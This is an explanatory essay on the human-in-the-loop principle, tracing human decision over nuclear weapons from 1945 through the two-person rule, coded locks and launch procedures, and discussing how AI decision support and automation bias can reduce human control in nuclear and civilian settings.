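# The human-in-the-loop principle: from nuclear command to autonomous weapons and AI policy

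## What does it mean to keep a human in the loop?

The human-in-the-loop principle requires that a person, not a machine, make certain grave decisions. In its strict form, a system cannot act until a person approves the particular action. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* gives a definition that the US Department of Defense adopted in 2012, and distinguishes such systems from those that a person only supervises and those that run without human involvement. The principle is best known for its use in the control of nuclear weapons, where several governments have promised to keep it whatever AI they adopt. The United States holds conventional weapons to a looser standard of human judgement. Civilian institutions also apply the principle to decisions such as prison sentences and findings of benefit fraud.

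The history of the principle raises three questions: what requiring a human decision achieved for nuclear weapons, where that requirement became a formality, and whether an arrangement developed for one kind of weapon can work for AI. All three are hard to answer as long as "the decision" counts as a single event. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) found broad agreement among states that people must keep control of nuclear decisions, yet no state has fully specified which actions that covers.

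### Five steps, and one false alarm

Any use of force can be split into five steps. Sensing collects signals, and assessing turns them into a belief about what is happening. Choosing selects a response, authorising makes that response an order, and executing carries it out.

The Pentagon divides the work differently. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) lists the Pentagon's five official functions of nuclear command and control, which consists of the people, procedures, sensors and communications through which a state orders nuclear weapons into use or holds them back. The functions are situation monitoring, planning, decision-making, force direction and force management. Situation monitoring covers both sensing and assessing. Much of the choosing happens during planning, before any crisis begins. Force direction is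 roughly execution plus the prevention of unauthorised use, while force management (training, deployment, maintenance) keeps the weapons ready and belongs to no particular decision. For the question of human control, the five-step version has one advantage over the Pentagon's list, because it separates a machine's report of an attack from a person's belief in it.

That gap mattered on 3 June 1980, when a display at Strategic Air Command (SAC), the headquarters of the US bomber force, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States at about 2:26 a.m. Eastern time. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Hart and Goldwater (1980) reconstructed the night for the Senate Armed Services Committee in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Defense Secretary Harold Brown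 to President Jimmy Carter, supplies many of the timings.

Infrared satellites automatically compared the heat of any burning rocket motor with the signatures of earlier Soviet launches, and ground radars, which track the missile itself, gave a separate check. The satellites had to be sensitive enough to miss no launch, so they also picked up many harmless events. Hart and Goldwater counted 78 conferences in 1979 about detections that might have threatened North America, and 69 more in the first half of 1980. But on 3 June the satellites and radars detected nothing. The reported missiles appeared only in messages between command posts. NORAD, the US–Canadian warning command in Colorado, constantly sent the other posts a test message with zeros where the number of attacking missiles would go, and a faulty circuit had started to replace some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's own screens got their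 data by another route, so its staff could not see what they were transmitting.

People had to assess the warning. SAC's officers telephoned NORAD, whose staff had no sign of a launch. Twelve minutes after the first false reading, displays at the Pentagon's command centre began to show 200 missiles, and shortly afterwards 220 intercontinental missiles, all of which had supposedly landed already. The senior duty officer opened a missile display conference, the lowest of three levels of consultation, then raised it to a threat assessment conference, which brings in more senior people such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. NORAD reported that there was no attack, and the conference closed 32 minutes after the first false display. Only the third level, a missile attack conference, brings in the president, and Hart and Goldwater found that nobody had ever convened one. The president,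 whose decision the whole system exists to carry out, therefore had no part in the most important judgement of the night.

If the warning had not been dismissed, the president would have joined an emergency conference to hear advice on how to respond, according to the Congressional Research Service (CRS). The president would then have decided alone, because the president has sole authority to order nuclear use and needs no one else's consent. Advisers may give their views but must then transmit and implement the order, according to the CRS's *Defense Primer* (2024).

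The more awkward case is a smaller choice that did come up, whether to ready the bombers. In less than two minutes, SAC ordered its bomber crews to their aircraft to start their engines. A duty officer gave the order, but he had instructions to alert the crews upon any indication of missile attack, and SAC took this precaution even when it knew the data to be ambiguous. Whoever wrote the instructions had already made the choice. Similarly, the Pacific command's airborne command post prepared for take-off because a threat assessment conference was under way. According to Hart and Goldwater, it took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. Many people carried out these steps that night, in cockpits and on runways, but they had the least say in whether the steps made sense.

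Hart and Goldwater concluded that trained people evaluated the data at every step and that only they could direct a response. That seems right about the path towards nuclear war but too generous about the starting of the engines. The warning was easy to reject because the numbers changed at random, different command posts had different figures, and the sensors contradicted them all. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose argument the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) summarises, thinks that a Soviet missile test at the same moment, or a serious crisis with Moscow, could have led jumpier officials to launch bombers or do worse. June 1980 is good evidence that people can reject an implausible warning, but much weaker evidence that they can reject a plausible one.

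AI is arriving mostly at the early steps. A Federation of American Scientists workshop report (2025) recorded a shared view among participants that AI is already part of nuclear command systems, mainly in early warning and signals processing. Su and colleagues add targeting and decision support to the areas under discussion. A government could therefore leave the authorising step as it was in 1980 and truthfully say that a human decides, while software increasingly shapes what that person believes about the attack and which options they see.

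### What the human decision is for

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) complain that policymakers who put a person into an automated process rarely explain what that person is supposed to do. They list nine possible reasons for including someone, some admirable and others less so, such as preserving the person's job. Four purposes matter most for grave decisions, but only three are on that list: catching errors, assigning responsibility and slowing the decision down.

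The missing purpose is keeping authority with the legitimate decider. It is one of the main aims of nuclear command's design. Cortino and Murphy describe an "always/never" requirement that the forces always be able to carry out a president's order and never launch or detonate a weapon without one. Criminal sentencing is a civilian example. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a case that Crootof and colleagues cite, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that scores a defendant's risk. But it treated the score as one tool among several and let judges reject parts of it, so the sentence remains the judge's decision. This purpose has little to do with the quality of decisions, since a legitimate decider can decide badly and remain legitimate.

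Catching errors is what most people have in mind when they ask for a human in the loop, and it is what the command posts did in June 1980. Michigan found out what happens without it. Its unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS that flagged people for fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them no longer checked, and began to take money from the wages and tax refunds of those who did not answer. No official was involved. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found an error rate of 93 percent. Where a human reviewer took part, 44 percent of the fraud findings were still wrong. After a class action the state agreed to involve a person in every fraud determination, which on those figures is a large improvement and nowhere near a cure. (The two groups of cases may also have differed in other ways, so the whole gap need not be the reviewers' doing.)

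A human decision can also settle who is responsible for the result. When General John Hyten commanded US nuclear forces, he said that his job was to give advice and that the authority to order a launch was the president's, which leaves little doubt that a launch would be the president's act. Russia took a similar position on the use of force in general in a 2024 comment to the United Nations. According to the Arms Control Association, it holds the human decision-maker responsible. In medicine, some software recommends a treatment but comes with a statement that it only presents information for the physician to consider. The physician makes the final decision and therefore bears the moral and legal responsibility.

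Keeping a human in the loop also slows decisions, which can be an advantage before an irreversible act such as a nuclear strike. After the June 1980 alerts, SAC changed its duty officer's instructions so that, under most conditions, he had to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors before he sent crews to their aircraft. Crootof and colleagues imagine a rule that a person must approve every high-frequency trade, which would destroy the speed that makes such trading profitable. They note that markets can manage without this rule because regulators can reset them, as was possible after the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading ran out of control.

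These purposes conflict, most clearly in the case of sole authority. Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start Nuclear War*, explains that the policy helps prevent a rogue commander or a mistake in a missile silo from starting a nuclear war, and that reformers now worry about a different danger, an unwise first strike by the president. Sole authority offers no protection against that danger, because the error would lie with the one person whose order everyone else must carry out. It does not provide more time to decide either. Ernest Moniz, a former energy secretary, and Sam Nunn, a former senator, argue in a proposal published by NTI, a nuclear security organisation, that the present procedures favour speed over consultation and deliberation. The obvious remedy, requiring a second person's consent, would catch some errors and add some delay, but it would also weaken the "always" half of the requirement,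 since an attack might kill or cut off the second person too.

A human in the loop can also be held responsible for errors they were poorly placed to catch. In August 2017 the US destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with another ship, killing ten sailors. Crootof and colleagues describe how the captain, faced with an error-prone new navigation system, had switched it to manual mode. He did not know that this removed safeguards and let helmsmen pass steering control between stations without noticing. The notice showing which station had control was in such small type that neither helmsman realised the wrong station was steering. The Navy found the captain at fault and charged him with homicide, then bought a modified version of the same system for its destroyers. The researcher M. C. Elish calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash,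 because the operator takes the blame and the technology keeps its reputation.

A person's role in the loop therefore determines what they need. Someone who is there to correct errors must be able to change the result. A person who only has to explain a decision needs to know how the machine reached it but doesn't need the power to change it, and one who is there only to take the blame just needs to be present.

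### When the person is there but does not decide

Much of the trouble comes from decision support, software that filters information or recommends options to a person who formally decides. The COMPAS score is one example, and the display at SAC was another. The person makes the final decision, but the software can still largely determine what it will be.

One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what it fails to report. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* lists it as a hazard of putting AI into early-warning sensors and decision-support tools for nuclear forces. The officers in June 1980 avoided it, partly because the same display boards showed sensor readings that flatly contradicted the false numbers.

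Nominal control is an arrangement in which a person formally decides but lacks the time, information or freedom to decide otherwise. Automation bias is a fault in how people judge. Nominal control is a fault in the position someone has put them in, and a perfectly alert person can suffer from it. SAC's duty officer lacked freedom, because his instructions told him what to do about any sign of attack. Information can be missing too: participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop worried most about AI output that supports a rapid decision and that no person can validate. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), a study of how such arrangements are built, *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*

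 being only the first part of its title, shows that they often fail for reasons outside the person's control, and its authors want the law to stop making scapegoats of the people involved.

The law can also pressure people to defer to a machine. Crootof and colleagues report that Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau worry about what would happen if medical software became better than doctors. Following its advice would become the accepted standard of care, and a physician who departed from it and harmed a patient would be liable. Physicians would still sign every decision, but they would have a strong reason never to disagree with the software.

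Time is the scarcest of the three in nuclear matters. In the May 2025 conflict, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistan, including one at an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. Su and colleagues cite an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister who said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. The officers in June 1980 took about half an hour to resolve a false alarm they had doubted from the start.

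## How did human decision over nuclear use become a rule?

The officers who handled the false alarm of June 1980 worked under a settled rule that only the president could order a nuclear strike. No such rule existed when the United States first used the bomb. On 25 July 1945 the acting Army chief of staff, Thomas Handy, instructed the commander of the strategic air forces to drop the first bomb on one of four Japanese cities as soon as the weather allowed after about 3 August, and to drop more as soon as they were ready (*Handy to Spaatz*, 1945). Nobody needed further approval from President Harry Truman to drop the second one on Nagasaki.

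Truman had little to do with the order to use the atomic bomb. He agreed informally to a plan already under way and never approved it in writing, according to *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, part of the historian Alex Wellerstein's project The President and the Bomb. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, gave the formal approval. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the bomb project and wrote the order, later described Truman's decision as "one of noninterference". A 1943 agreement also required the United States to get Britain's consent before using the bomb against a third country.

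The change came on 10 August, the day after Nagasaki. Groves told George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, that the next bomb would be ready for the first suitable weather after 17 or 18 August, about a week earlier than planned, according to the Marshall Foundation's *Gen. Marshall and Gen. Groves, August 1945* (2023). Marshall wrote on the memo, *Groves to Marshall on third atomic bomb (with reply)* (1945), that nobody was to release the bomb on Japan "without express authority from the President". Truman told his cabinet the same day that he had stopped the atomic bombing. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, noted in his diary that Truman found the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people too horrible and did not like killing "all those kids".

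Marshall's note is a better starting point for the rule than Hiroshima, although it covered only one bomb and one enemy in a war that was nearly over. It required a positive order from the president, whereas the July order had let the bombing continue unless he objected. Truman wanted to stop his own generals from continuing the bombing under that earlier order, and no machine was involved.

### Which people should decide

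After the war, the argument turned to who should hold the bombs. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave their production and custody to a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission. One clause, quoted in a staff study in FRUS (1952), the State Department's documentary series, let the president direct the commission to hand weapons over to the military for whatever use he thought the country's defence required. The act did not specify who could order an attack, but it gave the president indirect control, because the armed forces could not drop bombs they did not have and only he could order their transfer.

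The services repeatedly asked for custody of the weapons, arguing that they needed them close at hand to be ready for war. Truman mostly refused, in what historians call the custody dispute. He told David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, that the bomb was for wiping out "women and children and unarmed people" and had no military use, and he suspected that the military would treat it like any other weapon. When Lilienthal assured him that the commission did not want to use it either, Truman replied that this was why he believed in a civilian commission, according to an account in CrimeReads. He never let the military hold more than nine complete weapons, which were sent to Guam starting in 1951.

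Custody arrangements for the bomb left the formal question of who could order its use open for three years. In early 1946 General Hoyt Vandenberg, planning the force that became Strategic Air Command, wrote that someone at a very high level, "probably" the president, would choose the time and targets of an atomic attack. In May 1948 Kenneth Royall, the Secretary of the Army, asked for a ruling on whether the Joint Chiefs of Staff could use the bomb on their own initiative or whether the government would reserve the decision for the president or some other official. He said he was concerned that confusion about who was in charge could delay the response to a sudden attack. The State Department replied that the question had never officially come before it.

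Human decision over nuclear use became a rule in September 1948 with NSC-30, the National Security Council's *United States Policy on Atomic Warfare*. Paragraph 13 left the decision to use atomic weapons in war to "the Chief Executive when he considers such decision to be required". *The President and the Bomb* treats this as the first formal statement of the president's sole authority.

The paragraph reserving the decision for the president is a small part of NSC-30. Most of the paper deals with whether the United States should decide in advance to use the bomb or not to use it, and the council recommended doing neither. It thought a future war was too hard to foresee. It also feared that public debate would make the Soviet Union doubt American resolve and would alarm Western Europe, which relied on the bomb for its security. The council was trying to keep every option open, and leaving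 the choice to the president when the time came was a way to do that. It left the selection of targets mainly to the military, with some political guidance. Even in 1948, the president's control over authorising an attack was therefore much firmer than his control over its targets.

The council argued that a "prescription preceding diagnosis could invite disaster", meaning that leaders should not commit themselves before they know what they face. It was concerned about people making policy too early. Forty years later, when missile-warning computers existed, critics of automatic retaliation could have used the same sentence.

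No statute established the rule. In November 1950, after Truman's remarks about Korea had caused alarm, the White House announced that "by law" only the president could authorise the bomb's use. The President and the Bomb points out that this was wrong. The policy rested on guidance and directives, and defenders of sole authority only later began to base it on the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. The mistake has persisted in milder forms. When the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2017) held its first hearing on nuclear authority since 1976, its chairman, Bob Corker, credited political control to the 1946 act "and the subsequent practices", although it came mostly from the practices.

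Nothing about the weapon itself required a single decider either. In the Soviet Union, the Politburo, a committee, held the power to delegate nuclear use to the military. The United States could have required two officials to consent, and many people wrongly believe that it does. A procedure that Truman approved in September 1952 did involve a second official, the Secretary of Defense, but the secretary received only the authority that the president passed on and had no veto.

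### From custody to locks

Under Dwight Eisenhower, Truman's successor, the military gradually took possession of the stockpile, so civilian custody did not last as a safeguard. Newer "sealed-pit" weapons had their nuclear core permanently inside, so civilians could no longer store it separately, and planners expected to need the weapons at very short notice. By January 1961 the armed forces held 90 percent of a stockpile of more than 18,000 weapons. Eisenhower also authorized commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in some cases, a practice called predelegation. This kept the president as the legal source of authority while giving the military more freedom to act.

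Once the weapons were in military hands, a president who wanted to prevent unauthorised use could no longer rely on civilian guards. In June 1962 John F. Kennedy signed National Security Action Memorandum 160, which ordered permissive action links for the US nuclear weapons assigned to NATO forces in Europe. These are locks that keep a weapon from being armed without a code held by higher authority. Some of the weapons were meant for allied forces to deliver, so the locks had to stop foreign soldiers as well as American ones.

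The decision belongs with the custody dispute. Peter Feaver's *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), a study of civilian control over US nuclear weapons, treats the whole subject as a problem of relations between civilians and soldiers, namely how far political leaders should assert control and how far they should delegate it. That fits the documents from 1945 to 1962 well, because the feared decision-maker in all of them is another person. If anything, the 1962 lock used a machine to protect a human decision from other people.

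### When the machine became the worry

The pressure to act quickly, which eventually brought computers into the argument, began early. As soon as the Soviet Union began to build nuclear weapons, US planners marked its air defences, command centres, and missile and air bases as "time urgent" targets, to be struck as fast as possible once warning came in, according to the National Security Archive (2019). Top commanders also wanted the option of striking first if they learned that an attack was coming. A related idea, launch on warning, means firing nuclear missiles after sensors report an attack but before its warheads arrive. This saves the missiles from destruction on the ground, but it leaves the president only minutes to decide, on evidence entirely from machines.

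By 1981 the critics had a new target, the policy of launch on warning. Virginia Schaefer's essay *'Launch On Warning'* (1981), in the radical magazine *Science for the People*, called it "the Pentagon's computer game". Clifford Johnson, a Californian who claimed expertise in computers, sued Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger more than once over a similar complaint.

In July 1985, the Ninth Circuit heard *Clifford Johnson v. Caspar Weinberger* (1985), an early appeal in a challenge to launch on warning. Johnson's lawyer, Claudia Brisson, defined the practice as any set of procedures by which the United States might fire nuclear missiles in retaliation on an electronic warning, before anyone had conclusively confirmed that hostilities had begun. She argued that it was unconstitutional in two ways. Only Congress can declare war, and such a launch would start one without its approval. The Constitution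 also gives the president the power to wage war, and launch on warning would delegate that power "to a computer" and remove the president's discretion. She said Congress could cure the first fault by approving the policy, but not the second. The complaint included Hart and Goldwater's report on the false alarms of 1980 as evidence that the warning system made mistakes.

One judge stated the theory more clearly than Brisson had. If a computer would decide whether to strike, setting up the system was itself the decision to fight, because afterwards the country could commit an act of war "without any decision being made by anyone".

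John Penrose, for the government, said the issue was whether a court should be dealing with launch on warning at all, not whether it was "the dumbest idea since the Dred Scott decision" (the 1857 ruling that Black Americans could not be citizens). He argued that the Constitution leaves military and diplomatic affairs to the president and Congress, that Congress approved of the capability if it funded it, and that judges had no workable standard for assessing it. He also defended the idea a little, saying that an enemy submarine near Washington might destroy the country's leadership within minutes, and that a capability to respond anyway could discourage the attempt. A judge agreed that it would be a powerful deterrent.

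One weakness in Johnson's case was that his definition covered two different arrangements. In one, a computer launches the missiles and nobody decides. In the other, the president orders the launch because a computer has reported an attack. Only the first gives the decision to a machine, and Brisson struggled when the judges asked whether that capability existed or was merely threatened. The second, which is closer to nominal control, was the more realistic fear. In a later suit, Johnson alleged that reliance on error-prone computers made it more likely that missiles would be launched before "a positive, human identification of a nuclear attack". In that scenario, the president may still give the order, but nobody has assessed the warning first.

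No judge ruled on either version in that later suit. The district court dismissed it as a political question, one the Constitution leaves to the elected branches. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal on a different ground in *Clifford J. Johnson v. Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger* (1988). A plaintiff in federal court needs standing, which requires a definite personal injury, and the judges found Johnson's injury hypothetical and shared by everybody. His knowledge of computers gave him no personal stake. They thought such complaints belonged with the elected branches, and did not consider whether the political-question ruling was right. The result is odd if one takes the danger seriously, because the more people a mistaken launch would kill, the harder it would be for any one of them to claim a special injury.

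### An "affirmative human decision"

By then, Congress had already acted on missile defence, which Johnson's suit left out. Brisson had told the judges that she had no objection to weapons that intercept missiles, including those of the Strategic Defense Initiative ("Star Wars"), Ronald Reagan's programme for a shield against Soviet missiles. Some of the proposed defences were meant to hit missiles in the boost phase, the few minutes when their engines are burning, or in the post-boost phase, when they release their warheads. A defence that has to fire so quickly leaves little time to consult anyone by telephone, so its designers have an obvious reason to let a computer open fire.

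Section 224 of the US defence authorization act for 1988 and 1989, dated 4 December 1987, restricts federal work on command and control systems for missile defences. No federal agency may plan, fund or otherwise support the development of systems that would let these defences start directing damaging or lethal fire "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". The full wording appears in a note to the US Code's *Weapons development and procurement schedules* (2017).

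Here the contrast is finally between a human and a machine. A system that fires unless somebody stops it would not satisfy the word "affirmative", so supervision alone is not enough. In other respects the section asks for less than it may seem to:

- It restricts what agencies may develop and pay for, and only for defences in the boost and post-boost phases.
- The decision need not be the president's. An officer could make it, if that counts as an appropriate level.
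- The person must decide before the system can "initiate" fire. On a natural reading, one decision could release shots at many missiles, which falls short of approving each one.

The law also does not cover the launch of US nuclear missiles. By the end of 1987, Congress had required a human decision before certain weapons could shoot down a missile, but the president's control over nuclear launches still rested on directives and an interpretation of the Constitution.

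Section 224 appears to remain in force. An edition of the US Code certified in August 2025 still summarises it and does not mention a repeal. That omission is evidence that the section survives, because the editors do record the repeal of a neighbouring section of the same 1987 act and of other missile-defence provisions that Congress removed as recently as December 2024.

Congress returned to the subject in the defence act for fiscal 2026, this time to limit the role of contractors. Companies including SpaceX hoped to own parts of a new missile shield, the "Golden Dome", and license its use to the Pentagon. *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* (Toh, 2025) describes a section of the bill that bars such subscription arrangements for intercepting missiles and reserves decisions about targeting, launch and engagement for federal employees and the armed forces. Congress was therefore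 again dealing with the older question of which humans may decide, as well as the newer one about machines.

The phrase "man in the loop" does little to date the rule. It comes from engineering, where it describes a control system that includes a person, and neither NSC-30 nor section 224 uses it. The Pentagon did not issue its directive on autonomous weapons until 2012, a quarter of a century after Congress had written a requirement for human decision into law. There is only weak evidence that the "appropriate levels of human judgment" the Pentagon now requires for autonomous weapons derive from section 224's "appropriate level of authority". The wording is similar, but section 224's phrase concerns the rank of the person who decides, while the Pentagon's concerns how much judgement people exercise. The evidence linking section 224 to Truman is weaker still, because the section mentions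 neither the president nor the policy of 1948.

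## How does the two-person rule work, and when does it fail?

Giving only the president the authority to use nuclear weapons achieves little unless something stops everyone else from using them. Soldiers and technicians guard, move, repair and stand ready to fire the weapons every day, and any of them might make a mistake or act without orders. The main safeguard is the two-person rule, which requires two authorised people to be present for any critical act on a nuclear weapon, each able to spot an incorrect or unauthorised act by the other.

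The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) applies the rule to US nuclear weapons in military custody, and the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) fills in the details. ("Surety" is the military's word for safety, security and control together.) Both members of a pair need a reliability certificate, training and an assignment to the particular task; rank or a security clearance is not enough. They must know the task's safety requirements, be able to detect a wrong act promptly, and stop any they see.

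The Air Force calls the places where the rule applies no-lone zones, because nobody may be alone there with a weapon or a critical component. Staff must report a violation if a lone person had the opportunity to tamper, even if that person touched nothing. The instruction allows one member of a team of three or more to use a lavatory inside the zone, out of sight, as long as it offers no way to reach the weapon.

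Other provisions divide knowledge. When two combination locks secure a door during certain maintenance at a launch site, no member of the team may know both combinations. People cleared to read about ways to bypass a weapon's protections may not join a team that could gain access to a weapon.

Staff may depart from the two-person rule in an emergency that immediately threatens people or the security of a weapon, but a war exercise does not count as one. The rule also cannot be met in a single-seat aircraft. The Air Force bars pilots with only interim certification from flying such an aircraft with nuclear weapons on board, but a fully certified pilot is still alone with the weapons.

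Official claims for the rule have become more modest. The 2013 version, in The President and the Bomb's *USAF, Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)*, was meant to "make sure that a lone individual cannot" do something wrong. The current aim is to "minimize and detect opportunities" for it. The newer wording is probably just more accurate. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) defines even "prevent" as making an event less likely, without absolute assurance.

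### Choosing the second person

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015) governs who may do this work. A certifying official reviews each candidate's background investigation, health records and personnel file, then interviews the candidate in person. Drug testing is mandatory. The official must keep observing people after they start, investigators repeat the background check every five years, and certification can lapse or end at any time. Everyone in the programme must also report anything that might affect their own reliability or a colleague's. Two people with only interim certification, whose investigations are incomplete, may not form a pair.

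Candidates also need "a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty". Wiese's *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force article about missile crews, explains that the screening removes both people who might try to launch without orders and people who would be less likely to turn their keys when ordered. The Air Force therefore wants a second officer who will catch an unauthorised act but is unlikely to balk at an authorised order.

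### From order to launch

Public accounts of how crews launch a Minuteman, the US land-based missile, are general and mix older and current models. An alarm sounds in an underground launch control centre and a coded message comes over the loudspeakers. The two officers on duty open a locked box of authentication codes and must agree that the order is genuine, according to the National Park Service's *Minuteman Missle*. They then unlock a red steel safe holding two launch keys, strap themselves into their chairs in case of a nuclear strike on the site, and insert the keys. On the Minuteman II the sequence took less than five minutes, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles*.

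On today's Minuteman III, the crew must first enable the missile with a code, a step that a senior code controller interviewed by Wiese compares to cocking a pistol. The two officers then turn a key and three launch switches at the same time. On the older Titan II, the two key switches were too far apart for one person to operate both (Wellerstein 2018, *Two-man rule*).

Turning the keys sends a "launch vote", and the missile needs votes from two crews in different centres to launch. A centre can try to inhibit a launch, but several others acting together can override it if the launch is authorised.

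The override exists because each extra consent required makes an authorised launch less certain. If, for illustration, each officer failed to act on a valid order one time in 100, a crew that needs both officers would fail about one time in 50. The Air Force therefore keeps other launch centres available and lets an aircraft launch the missiles by radio if the underground crews cannot or will not.

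Using the five steps of sensing, assessing, choosing, authorising and executing, the checks fall as follows.

| Check | Step it covers | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Both officers authenticate the message | Authorising | Whether the order is genuine |
| Enabling code | Authorising | Whether higher authority has released the code |
| Joint key turn | Executing | Whether both officers in one centre will act |
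| Vote from a second crew | Executing | Whether another centre will act too |
| Power to inhibit | Executing | Whether another centre objects |
| Two-person rule for handling | Executing, and routine work on weapons | Whether each act on the weapon is correct and authorised |

None of these checks covers sensing, assessing or choosing, and none tests whether the order is wise. A genuine order to retaliate against missiles that did not exist would pass all of them. The crew cannot compare the order with the satellite data, and in its safety design the Air Force assumes that targeting data is valid when it arrives through national command channels. The president can start the sequence without a second person's agreement.

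### What a coded lock adds

The two-person rule can fail if both people agree to break it. A permissive action link, the coded lock that John F. Kennedy ordered for nuclear weapons in Europe in 1962, guards against this by also requiring a code that someone else holds. According to the Department of Defense's safety manual, such devices only delay a deliberate unauthorised act, so guards still have to recover the weapon.

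The manual treats permissive action links as part of the warhead. Land-based missiles have a separate "positive enable system" outside the warhead, which serves much the same purpose by requiring a code before launch.

Warheads also contain safety switches called stronglinks, which open the path to detonation only when they receive a particular pattern of electrical pulses. One pattern signals human intent. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, the weapon cannot store that pattern, so a person has to enter it before the weapon can detonate. But designers let some weapons disable themselves without human input, through a protection system that senses tampering and wrecks critical components.

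A lock protects a missile only if its code stays secret, which is why people have argued for so long about whether the code for unlocking Minuteman missiles was once 00000000. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s who later campaigned to abolish nuclear weapons, said it was. The House Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon whether this was true for the years from 1962 to 1977. The military replied that nobody had ever used such a code to enable a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

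Blair (2015) stood by his account, describing a panel inside the launch centres that crews had to set to eight zeros before turning their keys. He said that the crews all knew the number and that the missiles would not fire without it.

These accounts cannot both be right. Blair's work in a launch centre gives his account considerable weight, but he served in the Air Force only from 1972 to 1974, so he could not have seen the practice for most of the period in question. The Air Force ought to have better records, but it also had an obvious reason to deny the story. If Blair was right, the code did not restrain the crews, and only the keys, the second vote and the officers' character protected against a rogue launch. Current practice is different. Alston's *A Report from the Alert Force* describes how a missile wing replaces its launch codes every year.

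### When two people make the same mistake

A second person is meant to reduce the chance that a wrong act goes unnoticed, because both people would have to miss it. Suppose, for illustration, that each person misses a wrong act once in 100 times. If their errors are independent, both miss it once in 10,000 times (1/100 × 1/100).

Now suppose that a tenth of each person's errors have a cause that affects both people, such as a mistake in the checklist they share. Those errors occur once in 1,000 times, and the second person doesn't catch them. Each person's remaining errors occur nine times in 1,000, and they coincide by chance 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081 of the time. The total is 0.001081, or about one in 925, which is more than ten times the rate if all their errors were independent.

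Adding a third person barely improves matters. With independent errors, three people would all fail once in a million times. With the shared cause, they fail about once in 1,000, because the checklist misleads the third person too. Halving the shared portion of errors while keeping two people does more, and brings the figure to about one in 1,700. It is usually better to make two checkers different from each other than to find another one who resembles them. (The same arithmetic applies to the EU AI Act's requirement that two people verify certain biometric matches, if both look at the same misleading image.)

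Some of the Air Force's rules keep the checkers independent of each other, especially the vote from a second centre and the split lock combinations. Others make the checkers more likely to share the same mistakes. Staff must perform safety procedures exactly as written, so a mistake in the text reaches everyone. Crews train in the simulator together, and commanders teach their deputies on the job, which can pass on a commander's misunderstandings.

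Shared causes have also affected the missile force in practice. At Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota in 2008, three members of a launch crew fell asleep in a rest area while they had classified launch code devices with them. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the Air Force removed all three from missile duty and disciplined six other officers. A long shift is a more likely explanation than coincidence for all three falling asleep.

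An equipment fault can also cut several crews off from their missiles at once. In October 2010, a fault at F. E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming interrupted contact with 50 Minuteman missiles for nearly 45 minutes. An Air Force spokesman said the public had never been in danger (Cronk, 2010, *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say*). In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ex-Missileer*, John Noonan, a former launch officer at the base, blamed a single bad circuit board and called it a serious reliability problem. Both may be right, since losing contact with a missile is very different from launching it.

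The best-documented failure involves the people who carry out the rule. In January 2014 the Air Force announced that 34 launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana were implicated in cheating on their proficiency test (Garamone, *34 ICBM launch officers implicated in cheating probe*). The number soon grew to 92 and then to 100. Investigators could not substantiate nine of the allegations, which left 91 officers implicated at a base with roughly 190 launch officers (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Malmstrom Cheating Investigation Wraps Up*).

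If the base had paired its officers at random, nearly a quarter of its crews would have consisted of two implicated officers. Those crews would not necessarily have been incompetent, since some officers who cheated may have known the material well. But the two-person rule assumes that each officer knows enough to catch the other's mistakes, and commanders could no longer tell from the exam scores which officers did.

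Pressure from above was a shared cause. Officers believed they needed perfect scores to advance, according to WFAE (2014). The Observer-Reporter reported that the investigation found commanders demanded perfection while tacitly condoning rule-bending. In *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), the psychologist Donald Norman describes a related pattern in which the most dedicated workers get around safety requirements that interfere with their jobs, by propping open locked doors or writing down passwords.

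The reliability programme depends on colleagues reporting one another, but such reports do not seem to have exposed the cheating. Agents found test material on officers' phones during a drug inquiry, according to *9 nuclear missile wing leaders fired; commander resigns* (Harper, 2014). The investigators reported that the cheating might otherwise have stayed hidden, according to Newstalk KGVO. The Air Force removed nine commanders and let the head of the wing resign. Its reviews produced about 40 recommendations on testing, evaluation and leadership and more than 300 on morale and working conditions, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2015).

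### Can more checks make weapons less safe?

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at nuclear sites. Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) warned that adding them could backfire.

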